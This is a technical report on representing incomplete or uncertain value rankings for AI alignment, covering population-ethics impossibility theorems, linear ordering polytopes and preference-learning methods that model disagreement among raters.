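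Broome imagines a series of steadily improving options, each compared with the same option $B$. The early ones are worse than $B$, the late ones are better, and those in the middle are incommensurate with it. If the upper edge of the middle zone were blurred, then for some option there, it would be false that $B$ is better than the option, but not quite false that the option is better than $B$. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make the option better than $B$, so the edge cannot be blurred. A zone of incommensurateness would then need sharp edges, which is hard to believe. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, rejects this conclusion and defends an account in which two options are incommensurate because people may permissibly rank them in different ways.

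A set of utility functions can represent either Rabinowicz's account, with each function as a permissible ranking, or Broome's, with each function as one way of making "better" precise. But a partial order stores the same fourth value for vagueness, parity and options that have nothing to do with each other. If the difference matters to the people who will see the menu, the designer has to record the reason for that value separately.

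### Breaking a circle of comparisons

Eckersley uses partial orders to avoid reversing any of the conditions in a cyclic impossibility theorem. He calls a condition "uncertainly satisfied" if it requires one outcome to be at least as good as another but the ranking leaves the two incomparable. He then proves that avoiding a reversal this way requires at least two uncertainly satisfied conditions.

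Suppose the conditions require

$$x_1 \succeq x_2 \succeq \dots \succeq x_n \succeq x_1,$$

with at least one of the comparisons strict. They cannot all hold, because transitivity would make some outcome better than itself. Now suppose that only the last comparison is undecided, so that $x_n$ and $x_1$ are incomparable and all the others hold. By transitivity, $x_1 \succeq x_2 \succeq \dots \succeq x_n$ gives $x_1 \succeq x_n$. But then $x_1$ and $x_n$ are comparable, which contradicts the assumption. The numbering is arbitrary, so the same argument applies whichever comparison is the undecided one. At least two must be.

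Removing any two of the circle's comparisons is also enough if the circle is not connected to any other comparisons, because this breaks it into two chains. The designer can keep the ranking within each chain and leave everything in one chain incomparable with everything in the other. The result is transitive and reverses none of the original comparisons.

Eckersley suggests that Broome's theory of population ethics works this way. It resembles the critical-level rule but uses a range of critical levels instead of one. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 5, and one population is at least as good as another when it scores at least as high at every level in the range. Each score changes linearly with the level, so checking the two ends is enough. The table shows the scores at both ends, in trillions, for the four populations from earlier: $A$ (10 billion excellent lives), $M$ (slightly better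 lives for those people and 990 billion barely worthwhile lives), and $P_2$ and $P_3$ (a trillion people at welfare 2 and 3).

| Comparison | Condition | Scores at level 0 | Scores at level 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $P_3$ | Quality | 1 and 3 | 0.95 and −2 | incomparable |
| $P_3$ and $P_2$ | Egalitarian Dominance | 3 and 2 | −2 and −3 | $P_3$ better |
| $P_2$ and $M$ | Inequality Aversion | 2 and 2 | −3 and −3 | tie |
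| $M$ and $A$ | Dominance Addition | 2 and 1 | −3 and 0.95 | incomparable |

The tie satisfies Inequality Aversion, which only requires $P_2$ to be at least as good as $M$. Two of the four comparisons are undecided, the minimum that the theorem allows. But $A$ must also be incomparable with $P_2$, a pair that no condition compares directly, because if $A$ ranked at least as high as $P_2$, it would rank at least as high as $M$ too, and if $P_2$ ranked at least as high as $A$, so would $P_3$. At least three of the six pairs among the four populations must therefore stay undecided.

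### Where the count of two breaks down

The proof assumes that each condition requires one outcome to be at least as good as another. But Eckersley's wording of Dominance Addition requires only that the change from $A$ to $M$ "doesn't make a population worse". If $M$ and $A$ are incomparable, $M$ is not worse than $A$, so the condition is fully satisfied. With this wording, the order in the table leaves only Quality uncertainly satisfied, and Eckersley's theorem does not apply to his own example. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius gives a stronger version of Dominance Addition, which requires the change to make the population better. Incomparability does not satisfy that version, so two conditions are again uncertainly satisfied.

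The count can also fall to one when the same condition supplies several comparisons in a circle. For example, a condition might require that a big enough increase in the number of people always makes up for a slight drop in everyone's welfare. Applying it repeatedly leads from excellent lives to barely worthwhile ones, and a final judgement that the excellent lives were better closes the circle. A designer could break the circle by leaving two of the small steps undecided, and both belong to the same condition. The theorem is therefore about comparisons, and it gives a minimum number of conditions only when each comparison comes from a different condition.

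In a real system, far more than two comparisons stay undecided. The conditions apply to every possible population, so there are infinitely many circles, and breaking one affects others. Suppose a designer leaves $A$ and $P_3$ incomparable. A trillion people at welfare 4 are better off than a trillion at 3, so if $A$ ranked at least as high as the population at 4, it would also rank above $P_3$. The designer therefore cannot rank $A$ at or above a population of a trillion people at welfare 4 or any higher level.

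Whether the ranking fails Quality depends on why it leaves $A$ and $P_3$ undecided. If they are incomparable, it is false that $A$ is at least as good as $P_3$, so the ranking fails Quality. Eckersley accepts this, describing such conditions as "failed, but only weakly". If instead one is better and nobody knows which, or if "better" is vague, Quality may still be true, and the ranking leaves that open. The weak failure is easier to defend as an admission of ignorance or vagueness than as a claim about what is good.

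### Broome's neutral range

Broome's range of critical levels expresses a common intuition about having children. As Broome (2005) describes it, a new person's effects on others count, such as bringing joy to a family or using up resources, but the goodness of the new person's own life counts neither for nor against creating that person. He thinks people find this intuitive for a range of welfare levels, not just one.

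Broome has to treat the neutral range as one of incommensurateness or of vagueness, because "neutral" cannot mean that the world is equally good with or without the extra person. If it did, adding someone at the top of the range would be as good as adding someone at the bottom, since both would leave the world as good as before. But the world is plainly better if the new person has the better life.

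That avoids the contradiction but creates another problem, which Broome calls greediness. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics summarises the argument in *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, and it can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 10 and the world contains one person with welfare 50. Adding someone at 1 is neutral, so a world with welfare levels 50 and 1 is not worse than the original. A world where the same two people have levels 48 and 9 is better overall than the one with 50 and 1.

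The world with 48 and 9 cannot be worse than the original. If it were, the world with 50 and 1 would be worse still, and adding someone at 1 would not have been neutral. Yet the world with 48 and 9 ought to be worse, since the existing person has lost 2 and the new person's life is supposed not to count, so a supposedly neutral addition has offset a real loss.

The losses can be very large. With the same range, a plan that creates a million people at welfare 9 is incomparable with doing nothing even if existing people lose a total of 8.9 million units of welfare. A system that used this order would still list such a plan among the options that no other option beats.

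Rabinowicz replies that greediness does not make neutrality unacceptable. Qizilbash also defends neutrality against Broome in *On Parity and The Intuition of Neutrality*, arguing that a world with an extra person can be on a par with, or roughly equal to, the world without them. Greediness may be tolerable as a fact about value, since calling two worlds incommensurate does not recommend either. It is less tolerable in software, because people may read the lack of a verdict on a harmful plan as approval.

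Narrowing the range makes it less greedy, since each new person can cancel a smaller loss, but it also brings back something like the Repugnant Conclusion. With a range from 0 to 5, a trillion people at welfare 6 score 6 trillion at the bottom of the range and 1 trillion at the top. Population $A$, with 10 billion excellent lives, scores 1 trillion and 0.95 trillion. The trillion mediocre lives score higher at both ends, so they are better. Parfit grants that this would be much less repugnant if lives just above the range were reasonably good, as Broome supposes. To make sure they are, the designer has to raise the top of the range, which makes the range greedier.

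The range also softens the Sadistic Conclusion. With a range from 0 to 5, adding one person at −100 is incomparable with adding a hundred people at 1. The order therefore no longer ranks adding the miserable life as better, but it is still troubling that the order does not rank it as worse.

### Parfit's imprecision and Arrhenius's reply

Parfit wanted a firmer result, because he believed that many excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living. He used imprecision to defend this belief against what he calls the Continuum Argument. The argument starts with a world of excellent lives and moves to a much larger world where everyone is very slightly worse off. If the larger world is better, and each later step of the same kind is also an improvement, then by transitivity the final world, with a vast number of lives barely worth living, is better than the first.

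Parfit denies that each step is an improvement. He argues that neighbouring worlds are only imprecisely equal, because each step adds people but loses some of the best things in life. Since imprecise equality is not transitive, the last world can be worse than the first. The same structure appears in the example where the writer is not worse than the doctor but is worse than the more successful writer. Something of overwhelming value need not disappear at any single step, which removes one of the usual objections to absolute priorities.

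In a 2014 lecture, Parfit attributed the imprecision to differences in population size. Arrhenius (2016) examined that proposal in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision*, which appeared in the same issue of *Theoria* as Parfit's paper. But Parfit had changed his view at the last minute, partly because of Arrhenius's criticism, and now attributed the imprecision to conflicts between values, such as the quality of lives and the total quantity of welfare. Arrhenius's paper therefore addresses a view Parfit had dropped, and Arrhenius responded to the new one only in a 2022 chapter, after Parfit's death.

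The change matters in the four-condition circle, where two of the comparisons, $A$ with $P_3$ and $M$ with $A$, are between populations of different sizes. If only differences in size cause imprecision, those two comparisons must be the undecided ones, and Parfit loses the ranking of $A$ above $P_3$ that he hoped to preserve. To keep it, he needs to leave the comparison of $P_2$ with $M$ undecided, and these populations are the same size. Conflicts between values can explain this, since $M$ contains some excellent lives and $P_2$ has equality. Arrhenius argues more generally that the new kind of imprecision could undermine conditions about populations of equal size, and recalls urging Parfit to adopt it.

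Arrhenius still doubts that it solves the problem. Parfit's reply to the Continuum Argument depends on the best things in life vanishing over the series, leaving "Drab Z", a world where lives contain little good or bad. But lives can also be barely worth living because great goods come with almost as much suffering, as in a world Parfit calls "Roller-Coaster Z" and sets aside. Arrhenius points out that people at the end of the series might have as many of the best things as people at the start, but much more pain, so Parfit needs another reason to call the steps imprecise.

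Partial orders therefore let population ethics avoid reversing its conditions, but everyone who uses them gives up some comparisons. Broome's range leaves excellent lives incomparable with vast numbers of lives barely worth living. Parfit keeps that comparison but has to leave many choices between equality and excellence undecided.

### Learning a partial order from people

A designer need not write down the whole partial order. People can supply it through their choices if they can say when they are undecided. Eckersley observes that systems which already accept such answers tend to treat them as uninformative or as meaning that the two options are about equally good. Either way, the system then builds a total order.

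Benavoli and colleagues' system shows a person a set of options, lets them keep more than one, and looks for several utility functions that would explain the choices. In one example, each option is a number and a simulated person has two hidden utilities. When offered 2.8 and 6.8, the person keeps only 6.8, because its utilities (9.47 and 3.05) are both higher than those of 2.8 (7.25 and 1.79). When offered 5.2 and 6.8, the person keeps both, because the utilities of 5.2 (9.1 and 8.88) are slightly lower on the first and much higher on the second.

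The system starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth utility curves, and updates it to fit the choices. After 100 choices among 60 options, it recovered the shapes of both hidden curves. It could not recover their exact heights, because the choices depend only on the order of each curve's values.

The learner also has to assume a rule for which options people keep. The person in the example keeps every option that is best on at least one utility. Another rule is to keep every option that no other option dominates. The two rules agree on pairs but can differ on larger sets. Offered rescue plans A, B and C, someone following the first rule keeps A and C, while someone following the second also keeps B, the compromise. A learner that assumes the wrong rule will draw the wrong conclusions from whether people keep B.

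When people are forced to pick one option, their undecided comparisons look like mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues model a person with two utilities who, when forced to choose, combines them using a weight $w$ that varies a little from choice to choice. Suppose the person must choose between plans A and C, with the utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the table of rescue plans. Plan A scores $20w + 10(1-w)$ and plan C scores $10w + 20(1-w)$, so the person picks A whenever $w$ is above 0.5. If $w$ averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they pick A about 69% of the time and C about 31%.

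A learner that assumes one utility function would treat this person as unreliable, since they reverse themselves when asked the same question again. Benavoli and colleagues show that the choices closely match those of someone with a single utility and random errors, except that the size of the errors depends on the pair being compared. The same person would always pick plan E over plan B, because E wins at any weight. A learner that assumes equally large errors for every pair would conclude that A and C are nearly equal in value, when in fact they differ greatly in opposite directions. It would then always choose A because of a 69% majority that reflects no settled judgement.

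The result depends on how people resolve their indecision, and Benavoli and colleagues do not test whether real people use a wavering weight. If someone always favoured soldiers when torn, their choices would look consistent and the learner would never detect the conflict.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, ask people for one of four answers that match Eckersley's four values. Their model converts differences in utility into a probability for each answer. With two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first option's advantage on each. The answers receive these scores:

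- first option better: $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$
- second option better: $-(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$
- equal: a constant $\alpha$
- incomparable: $\gamma\,|\delta_1 - \delta_2|/\sqrt{2} + \beta$

The probability of an answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The constants describe how readily a person gives the last two answers. For plans A and C, the differences are 10 and −10. If $\alpha = \gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, someone comparing them would answer "incomparable" more than 99% of the time. The same person comparing E with B, where the differences are 5 and 1, would prefer E about 78% of the time.

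Fitting a model like this is harder than fitting an ordinary preference model. Learning algorithms work best with a convex loss, an error measure shaped like a single bowl, because any downhill path leads to the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can have a convex loss and also give sensible answers in extreme cases. Roughly, "incomparable" has to be the most likely answer when the first option is far ahead on one objective and far behind on the other, and also when the positions are reversed, but not at the point in between where the options are equal. The loss tends to have separate low points, and the algorithm may stop at one that isn't the best fit.

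The designer must also decide how many utility functions to look for. Drago and colleagues assume the designer knows the objectives, such as speed and safety for a car, and tells people to judge by them. Finding the smallest number of functions that reproduce a given partial order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Even checking whether three functions are enough is intractable in general.

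Letting people say they are undecided can reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people who hold several priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible and protecting their own family. These priorities sometimes conflict, as in a choice between their mother and a thousand strangers. When the simulated people had to choose anyway and did so at random, by habit or by a fixed priority, the learned preferences were much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others. When they could report indecision, the learning algorithm needed considerably fewer questions, even if a single "can't decide" answer covered both conflict and indifference. Such an answer is informative because it shows where competing priorities balance.

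Flanigan and Si also identify priorities that questions about single cases cannot reveal. For example, someone may want a rule not to place its harms disproportionately on one group. The fair choice between sparing two sets of five people then depends on whom the rule spares in other cases, and a person who sees only one case cannot express that, even with four possible answers. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about their priorities directly and using the answers to interpret the comparisons.

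## Uncertain orderings: attaching probabilities to complete rankings

An uncertain ordering gives each total order of the outcomes a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A designer who thinks soldiers should probably come first can therefore give more probability to the orders that put them first. With a partial order, the designer would have to either rank soldiers first outright or leave the comparison undecided.

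Take three of the rescue plans from earlier: plan A saves ten soldiers, plan B saves four soldiers and four civilians, and plan C saves ten civilians. A designer might hold these credences:

| Ranking, best first | Idea behind it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | soldiers matter most | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | civilians matter most | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | both groups should have some survivors | 0.2 |

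As a formula, the pairwise probability of $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{R \text{ with } a \text{ above } b} P(R).$$

Here $P(A \succ B) = 0.5$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$ and $P(A \succ C) = 0.7$.

Eckersley defines an uncertain ordering in two ways. In the formal part of *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, it is a function that takes two outcomes and returns the probability that the first is better, given the available evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, it is a probability distribution over total orders. The two definitions are not equivalent, because some sets of pairwise probabilities cannot be produced by any distribution over total orders, while others can be produced by many.

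Eckersley also assigns 0.5 to outcomes that seem exactly equally good, to avoid dealing with ties. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean either a tie or evenly split uncertainty about which outcome is better, whereas a partial order distinguishes the two. Slightly improving one outcome would distinguish them here too, because the probability that it is better should rise from 0.5 to 1 if the outcomes were tied, but may barely change if their ranking was uncertain.

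### Which pairwise probabilities fit together

For any three outcomes, the pairwise probabilities of an uncertain ordering satisfy

$$P(a \succ c) \le P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ c).$$

This holds because any ranking that places $a$ above $c$ must place $b$ either below or above $a$. If $b$ is below $a$, the ranking counts towards $P(a \succ b)$. If $b$ is above $a$, it is also above $c$, so the ranking counts towards $P(b \succ c)$. Every ranking that contributes to the left-hand side therefore also contributes to the right-hand side.

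Eckersley extends this to longer chains and adds a lower limit. In a chain $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, the outcome $x_1$ can fall below $x_n$ only if at least one link in the chain is reversed. So

$$P(x_1 \succ x_n) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \bigl(1 - P(x_i \succ x_{i+1})\bigr).$$

If a chain has three links and each has probability 0.9, the first outcome ranks above the last with probability at least 0.7.

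A system that estimates every pair separately can violate these limits. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of A over B, B over C, and C over A. Given the first two probabilities, $P(A \succ C)$ must be at least 0.8, so $P(C \succ A)$ can be at most 0.2, and no distribution over rankings yields all three. Eckersley acknowledges that real systems might produce numbers like these, and that an agent relying on them would have contradictory preferences.

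Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, looked for such violations in 20 open-weight language models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of gambles and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. Each model took 30 tests, which combined five sets of five gambles with six wordings of the question. The models were run at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. The average model's probabilities were consistent with a distribution over rankings in 25 of the 30 tests at the lowest temperature and 28 at the highest.

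The improvement probably doesn't mean that the models became more coherent. Song and colleagues point out that a higher temperature pushes every probability towards 0.5, and that a set of probabilities all equal to 0.5 always passes the test. When they gave twelve of the models a record of their own ten most recent choices, the average number of passes fell from about 26 to 17. The models are smaller and older than today's leading systems, and the choices were about money, not ethics. But the experiment shows that asking a model about one pair at a time is an unreliable way to obtain an uncertain ordering.

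### Five options and six

With up to five options, the three-way inequality is a complete test. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* states it in the form

$$1 \le P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) + P(z \succ x) \le 2.$$

If this holds for every three options, and $P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ x) = 1$ for every pair, some distribution over rankings is guaranteed to produce the probabilities when there are at most five options, but not when there are more. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) credits this result to a 1980 paper by T. Dridi.

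It fails, for example, with six options $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Each $x$ has probability 1/2 of ranking above the $y$ with the same number and probability 0 of ranking above the other two $y$'s. Each $x$ also has probability 1/2 of ranking above any other $x$, and the same holds among the $y$'s. Every group of three options passes the test.

Yet no distribution fits. Since $x_2$ never ranks above $y_1$, and $x_1$ never ranks above $y_2$, a ranking that placed $x_1$ above $y_1$ and also $x_2$ above $y_2$ would contain the circle

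$$x_1 \succ y_1 \succ x_2 \succ y_2 \succ x_1.$$

The same goes for the other numbers, so a ranking can place at most one $x$ above its partner. The probabilities of the three placements can therefore sum to at most 1, but here they sum to 1.5.

The condition this example breaks is one of the fence inequalities. *Facets of the linear ordering polytope* (Doignon, Fiorini and Joret, 2005) traces the general problem to work by Guilbaud in 1953 and by Block and Marschak in 1960, and reports that people once thought the simple conditions were the only ones. Michael Cohen and Jean-Claude Falmagne found the fence inequalities in a 1978 working paper, and operations researchers later discovered them independently. *Induced binary probabilities and the linear ordering polytope* (Fishburn, 1992) reviewed the status of the problem.

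The polytope in these titles represents the problem geometrically. Each ranking is a point whose coordinates are 1 for every pair it places in a given order and 0 for every pair it reverses. Mixtures of rankings fill in the solid shape between these points, and a set of pairwise probabilities is possible exactly when it lies in that shape. Each flat face corresponds to one inequality. Doignon and Rexhep report 40 faces for five options, 910 for six, 87,472 for seven and at least 488,602,996 for eight. They also explain that nobody expects a manageable list in general, because it would provide a fast method for a class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

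*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) avoids listing every ranking by treating each one as a route through a network. A route starts with no options ranked and adds one at each step until all are ranked. A probability distribution over rankings then becomes a flow through the network, and a computer can search for a flow that matches the given probabilities. For eight options the network has only 1,024 steps, but that number more than doubles with each added option.

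A designer can avoid the problem by storing a short list of rankings with their weights and calculating the pairwise probabilities from that list, since probabilities calculated this way are always consistent.

### How much doubt a circle requires

The impossibility theorems still apply to uncertain orderings, but an uncertain ordering can spread the violations over several conditions. Suppose $n$ conditions together require a cycle in which $x_1$ ranks above $x_2$, $x_2$ above $x_3$, and so on until $x_n$ ranks above $x_1$. Let $v_i$ be the probability that the uncertain ordering violates condition $i$.

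Any one total order must break at least one condition, because a transitive ranking cannot contain the whole circle. So the average number of broken conditions, weighted by the probabilities of the rankings, is at least 1. That average is the sum of the individual violation probabilities:

$$v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n \ge 1.$$

If all $n$ violation probabilities were below $1/n$, their sum would be below 1. At least one condition must therefore have a violation probability of $1/n$ or more.

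An equal mix of $n$ rankings reaches this limit exactly. The first ranking is $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, and each later one moves the top outcome of the previous ranking to the bottom. Each ranking breaks one condition, and no two break the same one. For the four populations from the earlier theorem, the rankings are as follows, each with a probability of 25%.

| Ranking, best first | Condition it breaks | Rule that gives a similar ranking |
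|---|---|---|
| $A, P_3, P_2, M$ | Dominance Addition | total welfare above a critical level of 5 |
| $P_3, P_2, M, A$ | Quality | total welfare |
| $P_2, M, A, P_3$ | Egalitarian Dominance | none of the rules discussed |
| $M, A, P_3, P_2$ | Inequality Aversion | welfare of the best-off person |

Eckersley proves the same limit with a longer argument. He starts from the lower limit for chains, sets out to minimize the largest violation probability, argues from symmetry that all the links should be equally probable, and solves for where two lines cross. The later steps are unnecessary because the lower limit for chains, applied to a circle, already implies that the violation probabilities add up to at least 1. This bound on the sum is also more informative than $1/n$, because it shows that a designer who lowers one violation probability to the minimum must accept a higher one elsewhere.

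The sum is also why partial orders needed at least two undecided comparisons. If only one condition in the circle had any chance of being violated, that chance would have to be 1, so the condition would not be uncertain.

The 25% mix should not be a target, because its third ranking places a trillion people at welfare 2 above a trillion people at welfare 3, which almost nobody believes. A designer who is certain of Egalitarian Dominance must give that ranking a probability of 0. Every ranking with a positive probability then violates at least one of the other three conditions, so at least one of those conditions has a violation probability of a third or more. If the designer treats $k$ of the $n$ conditions as certain, this lower limit rises to $1/(n-k)$.

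Credences don't have to be spread evenly either. Someone with 50% credence in total welfare, 30% in the critical-level rule and 20% in the best-off rule has a 50% chance of violating Quality. That is well above the theoretical minimum, but lowering it to satisfy a formula would misrepresent what this person believes.

### What pairwise probabilities leave out

Even consistent pairwise probabilities may not determine the probabilities of complete rankings. Suppose three plans are ranked A, B, C with probability 1/2 and C, B, A with probability 1/2. Each plan then ranks above each of the others with probability 1/2, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally likely. But B, the compromise plan, never ranks first in the first case, while in the second it ranks first with probability 1/3.

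An equal mix of B, A, C and C, A, B also gives 1/2 for every pair, but plan B is best half the time. So if a system stores only the pairwise probabilities, it can determine only that B's chance of being best is between 0 and 1/2. This matters for any rule that selects the option most likely to be best. It also matters to a committee that wants to know whether B is a compromise that nobody ranks last, as in the first mix, or an option that half of them rank last, as in the third.

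The loss grows quickly with the number of options. Six options have 720 possible rankings but only 15 pairs, so 15 numbers have to summarise up to 719 independent probabilities. Asking more people about pairs cannot recover the lost information. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that a designer who wants to know how often each option comes first has to ask people for full rankings, or for their favourite out of a larger set.

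### Turning probabilities into a partial order

A designer with an uncertain ordering can derive a partial order from it by ranking $a$ above $b$ only when every ranking with a positive probability does so. The result is always transitive, because if all these rankings place $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, they all place $a$ above $c$. The previous section applied the same rule to sets of utility functions. In the soldiers example, the rule leaves only the comparison between friendly soldiers and friendly civilians undecided.

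Under unanimity, even a very unlikely ranking can block a comparison. If a designer adds one ranking with a probability of 0.1% that reverses everything the others agree on, no comparisons remain. The designer could relax the rule by ranking $a$ above $b$ whenever $P(a \succ b)$ reaches some threshold, such as 90%.

Any threshold below 1 can produce a cycle if there are enough outcomes. With three outcomes and an equal mix of the three rotated rankings, $x_1$ beats $x_2$, $x_2$ beats $x_3$ and $x_3$ beats $x_1$, each with probability 2/3. A threshold of 60% would accept all three comparisons, which form a cycle. With ten outcomes, an equal mix of the ten rotated rankings gives each comparison in the cycle a probability of 9/10, so a 90% threshold would accept them all.

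The inequality for violation probabilities sets a minimum size for a circle. If every comparison in a circle of $n$ outcomes has a probability of at least $t$, each violation probability is at most $1-t$, so $n(1-t)$ must be at least 1. A circle therefore needs at least $1/(1-t)$ outcomes, which is four for a threshold of 75% and a hundred for 99%. At 90% it needs at least ten, so a triage program choosing among five patients would never encounter a circle, but a planner searching through thousands of policies could.

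Keeping only the pairwise comparisons that meet a probability threshold can break transitivity even without creating a cycle. If $P(a \succ b)$ and $P(b \succ c)$ are both 0.9, $P(a \succ c)$ may be as low as 0.8. A 90% threshold would then rank $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$ but leave the order of $a$ and $c$ undecided, which a partial order does not allow. Adding $a \succ c$ would restore transitivity, but its probability would be below the designer's threshold.

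A safer approach is to discard the least probable rankings and then require unanimity among the rest. If the remaining rankings have a total probability of 95%, every comparison they agree on has a probability of at least 95%, and the result is transitive for any number of options. The discarded views no longer affect the result, which is easier to accept for far-fetched theories than for the views of 5% of a population.

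Going in the other direction, from a partial order to an uncertain ordering, requires information that the partial order does not contain. The designer could list every total order that agrees with the partial order and treat them as equally likely. For two incomparable plans, A and C, that gives each a 50% chance of ranking higher. If the designer then adds $A^+$, a slightly better version of A that is also incomparable with C, three rankings agree with the partial order: $A^+, A, C$; $A^+, C, A$; and $C, A^+, A$. Only the first places A above C, so the probability that A ranks above C drops to a third, even though neither plan has changed.

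### Learning the rankings from many people

Eckersley expected a machine-learning model to produce an uncertain ordering, ideally after training on many people's judgements about many real or imagined cases. Standard preference learning is not designed for this because it treats disagreement as random error.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data, such as who answered, which criterion they applied or how careless they were. They prove that, with enough data on every pair, the standard method resolves the disagreement by ranking options according to their average probability of beating the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

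They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would prefer to read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the money.

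Distributional preference learning replaces each option's single score with a probability distribution over scores. A wide distribution suggests that something hidden is affecting raters' judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot data that combined two sets of instructions. Some raters had been told to favour helpful and honest answers, and others to favour answers that did not go along with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without data on which raters had which instructions. A cautious rule that penalised answers with widely spread scores also made the model much less likely to favour answers produced by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

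This was a step towards uncertain orderings, but a separate distribution for each option does not determine a distribution over rankings. Suppose half the raters give option A a score of 10 and half give it 2, while half give option B a 9 and half give it 1. If the raters who gave A a 10 also gave B a 9, everyone ranks A above B. If they gave B a 1 instead, only half the raters rank A above B. The score distributions are identical in the two cases.

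Halpern and colleagues learn a system of several reward functions, each of which ranks every possible answer to a prompt, and a weight for each function. They call the system "pairwise calibrated" if, for any two answers, the total weight of the functions that rank the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In this report's terms, a pairwise calibrated system is an uncertain ordering whose pairwise probabilities match the population's preferences.

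For example, if 70% of people prefer one answer, the best a single reward function can do is rank that answer higher, which implies that 100% prefer it. The error is 0.3, or 0.09 when squared. Two functions that rank the answers in opposite orders, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, have no error on that pair. It is harder to choose functions that work for thousands of pairs at once. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect match is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known shares. But a small set of functions can come close, because the number needed depends on the error the designer will tolerate, not on the number of people.

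Their practical method builds the system one function at a time:

1. Train a reward function on the share of people who preferred each answer, not just on the majority's choice.
2. Measure the gap between those shares and the shares the system currently implies.
3. Train another function on the gap, add it and readjust all the weights.
4. Repeat until the improvement stops.

Halpern and colleagues tried this on four collections of comparisons, three with human votes and one with scores generated by models. On each, two to four functions matched the shares better than any single function could, even one that always sided with the majority. The gains tapered off at around six functions. The observed shares were rough because the datasets had only about four to ten votes per comparison. However, they show that this sampling error adds the same expected amount to every system's score, so it does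 not favour one over another.

The method does not require knowing who cast which vote, which protects privacy and avoids sorting people into fixed groups. Without that information, however, it may learn rankings that no voter holds. If half the voters rank the rescue plans A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, a system that combines B, A, C with C, A, B is perfectly calibrated. Yet it contains neither of the voters' rankings, and it puts B, the compromise, first half the time although nobody does.

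Halpern and colleagues accept that infinitely many mixtures fit the same votes, so they look for any mixture that matches and do not claim to recover real groups. They also prove that a designer can remove functions that disagree extremely with the population and still keep the error within a limit. This guards against including a bizarre ranking only because it helps the mixture match the votes, but the calculation cannot distinguish such a ranking from a small minority's sincere view.

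A system can find real groups only if it keeps track of who said what. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that acts over many steps. It assumes that members of a society largely agree on what each value means but weight the values differently. In one test, simulated firefighters balance professionalism (following best practice) against "proximity" (saving lives above all else).

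The system asks each person which of two behaviours better serves a particular value and which they prefer overall. It uses the answers about particular values to train a shared score for each value, and the overall preferences to sort people into groups, each with its own weights. It alternates between assigning people to the group whose weights best predict their answers and adjusting the weights and scores to fit the new groups. While the system learns how to act, it asks about the behaviours it is currently considering, so that the scores are accurate for the choices it will face.

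Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated firefighters with five sets of weights. It predicted about 97% of their overall preferences, compared with 92% for an existing algorithm. In eight runs out of ten, however, it found four groups instead of five. In a driving task with 28 simulated people and 14 sets of weights, it found between four and six groups and predicted about 91% of preferences. Some of this merging is by design, since the method gives up some accuracy to produce fewer, more distinct groups.

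Giving each group's ranking a probability equal to the group's share of the population produces an uncertain ordering made of views that people recognisably hold. But the tests used only simulated people, who matched the method's assumptions exactly by adding up the values with fixed weights. Someone who insists that some soldiers and some civilians must survive, whatever the totals, does not reason this way and would be placed in a group that does not fit them. People may also disagree about what professionalism is, in which case there is no shared score to learn.

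### When the probabilities measure disagreement

Eckersley's probabilities are credences about which ranking is correct. A system trained on many people's judgements learns what share of them hold each view, and Eckersley does not explain how to convert those shares into credences.

The share of people who favour a ranking can differ greatly from the credence it deserves. Suppose 100 people judge independently whether soldiers or civilians should come first, each has a 60% chance of being right, and neither answer seemed more likely beforehand. If 75 say soldiers and 25 say civilians, the odds in favour of soldiers are $(0.6/0.4)^{75-25}$ to 1, or more than 600 million to 1, so the credence should be almost 100% even though the share is 75%. If instead all 100 people had got their opinion from the same source, their agreement would count for little more than one person's judgement, and the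 credence might be close to 60%. A share is evidence about the correct ranking only given assumptions about how reliable and how independent people are.

More data also affects credences and population shares differently. As evidence about a factual or moral question accumulates, a credence should usually move towards 0 or 1, whereas surveying more people only makes the estimate of a share more precise.

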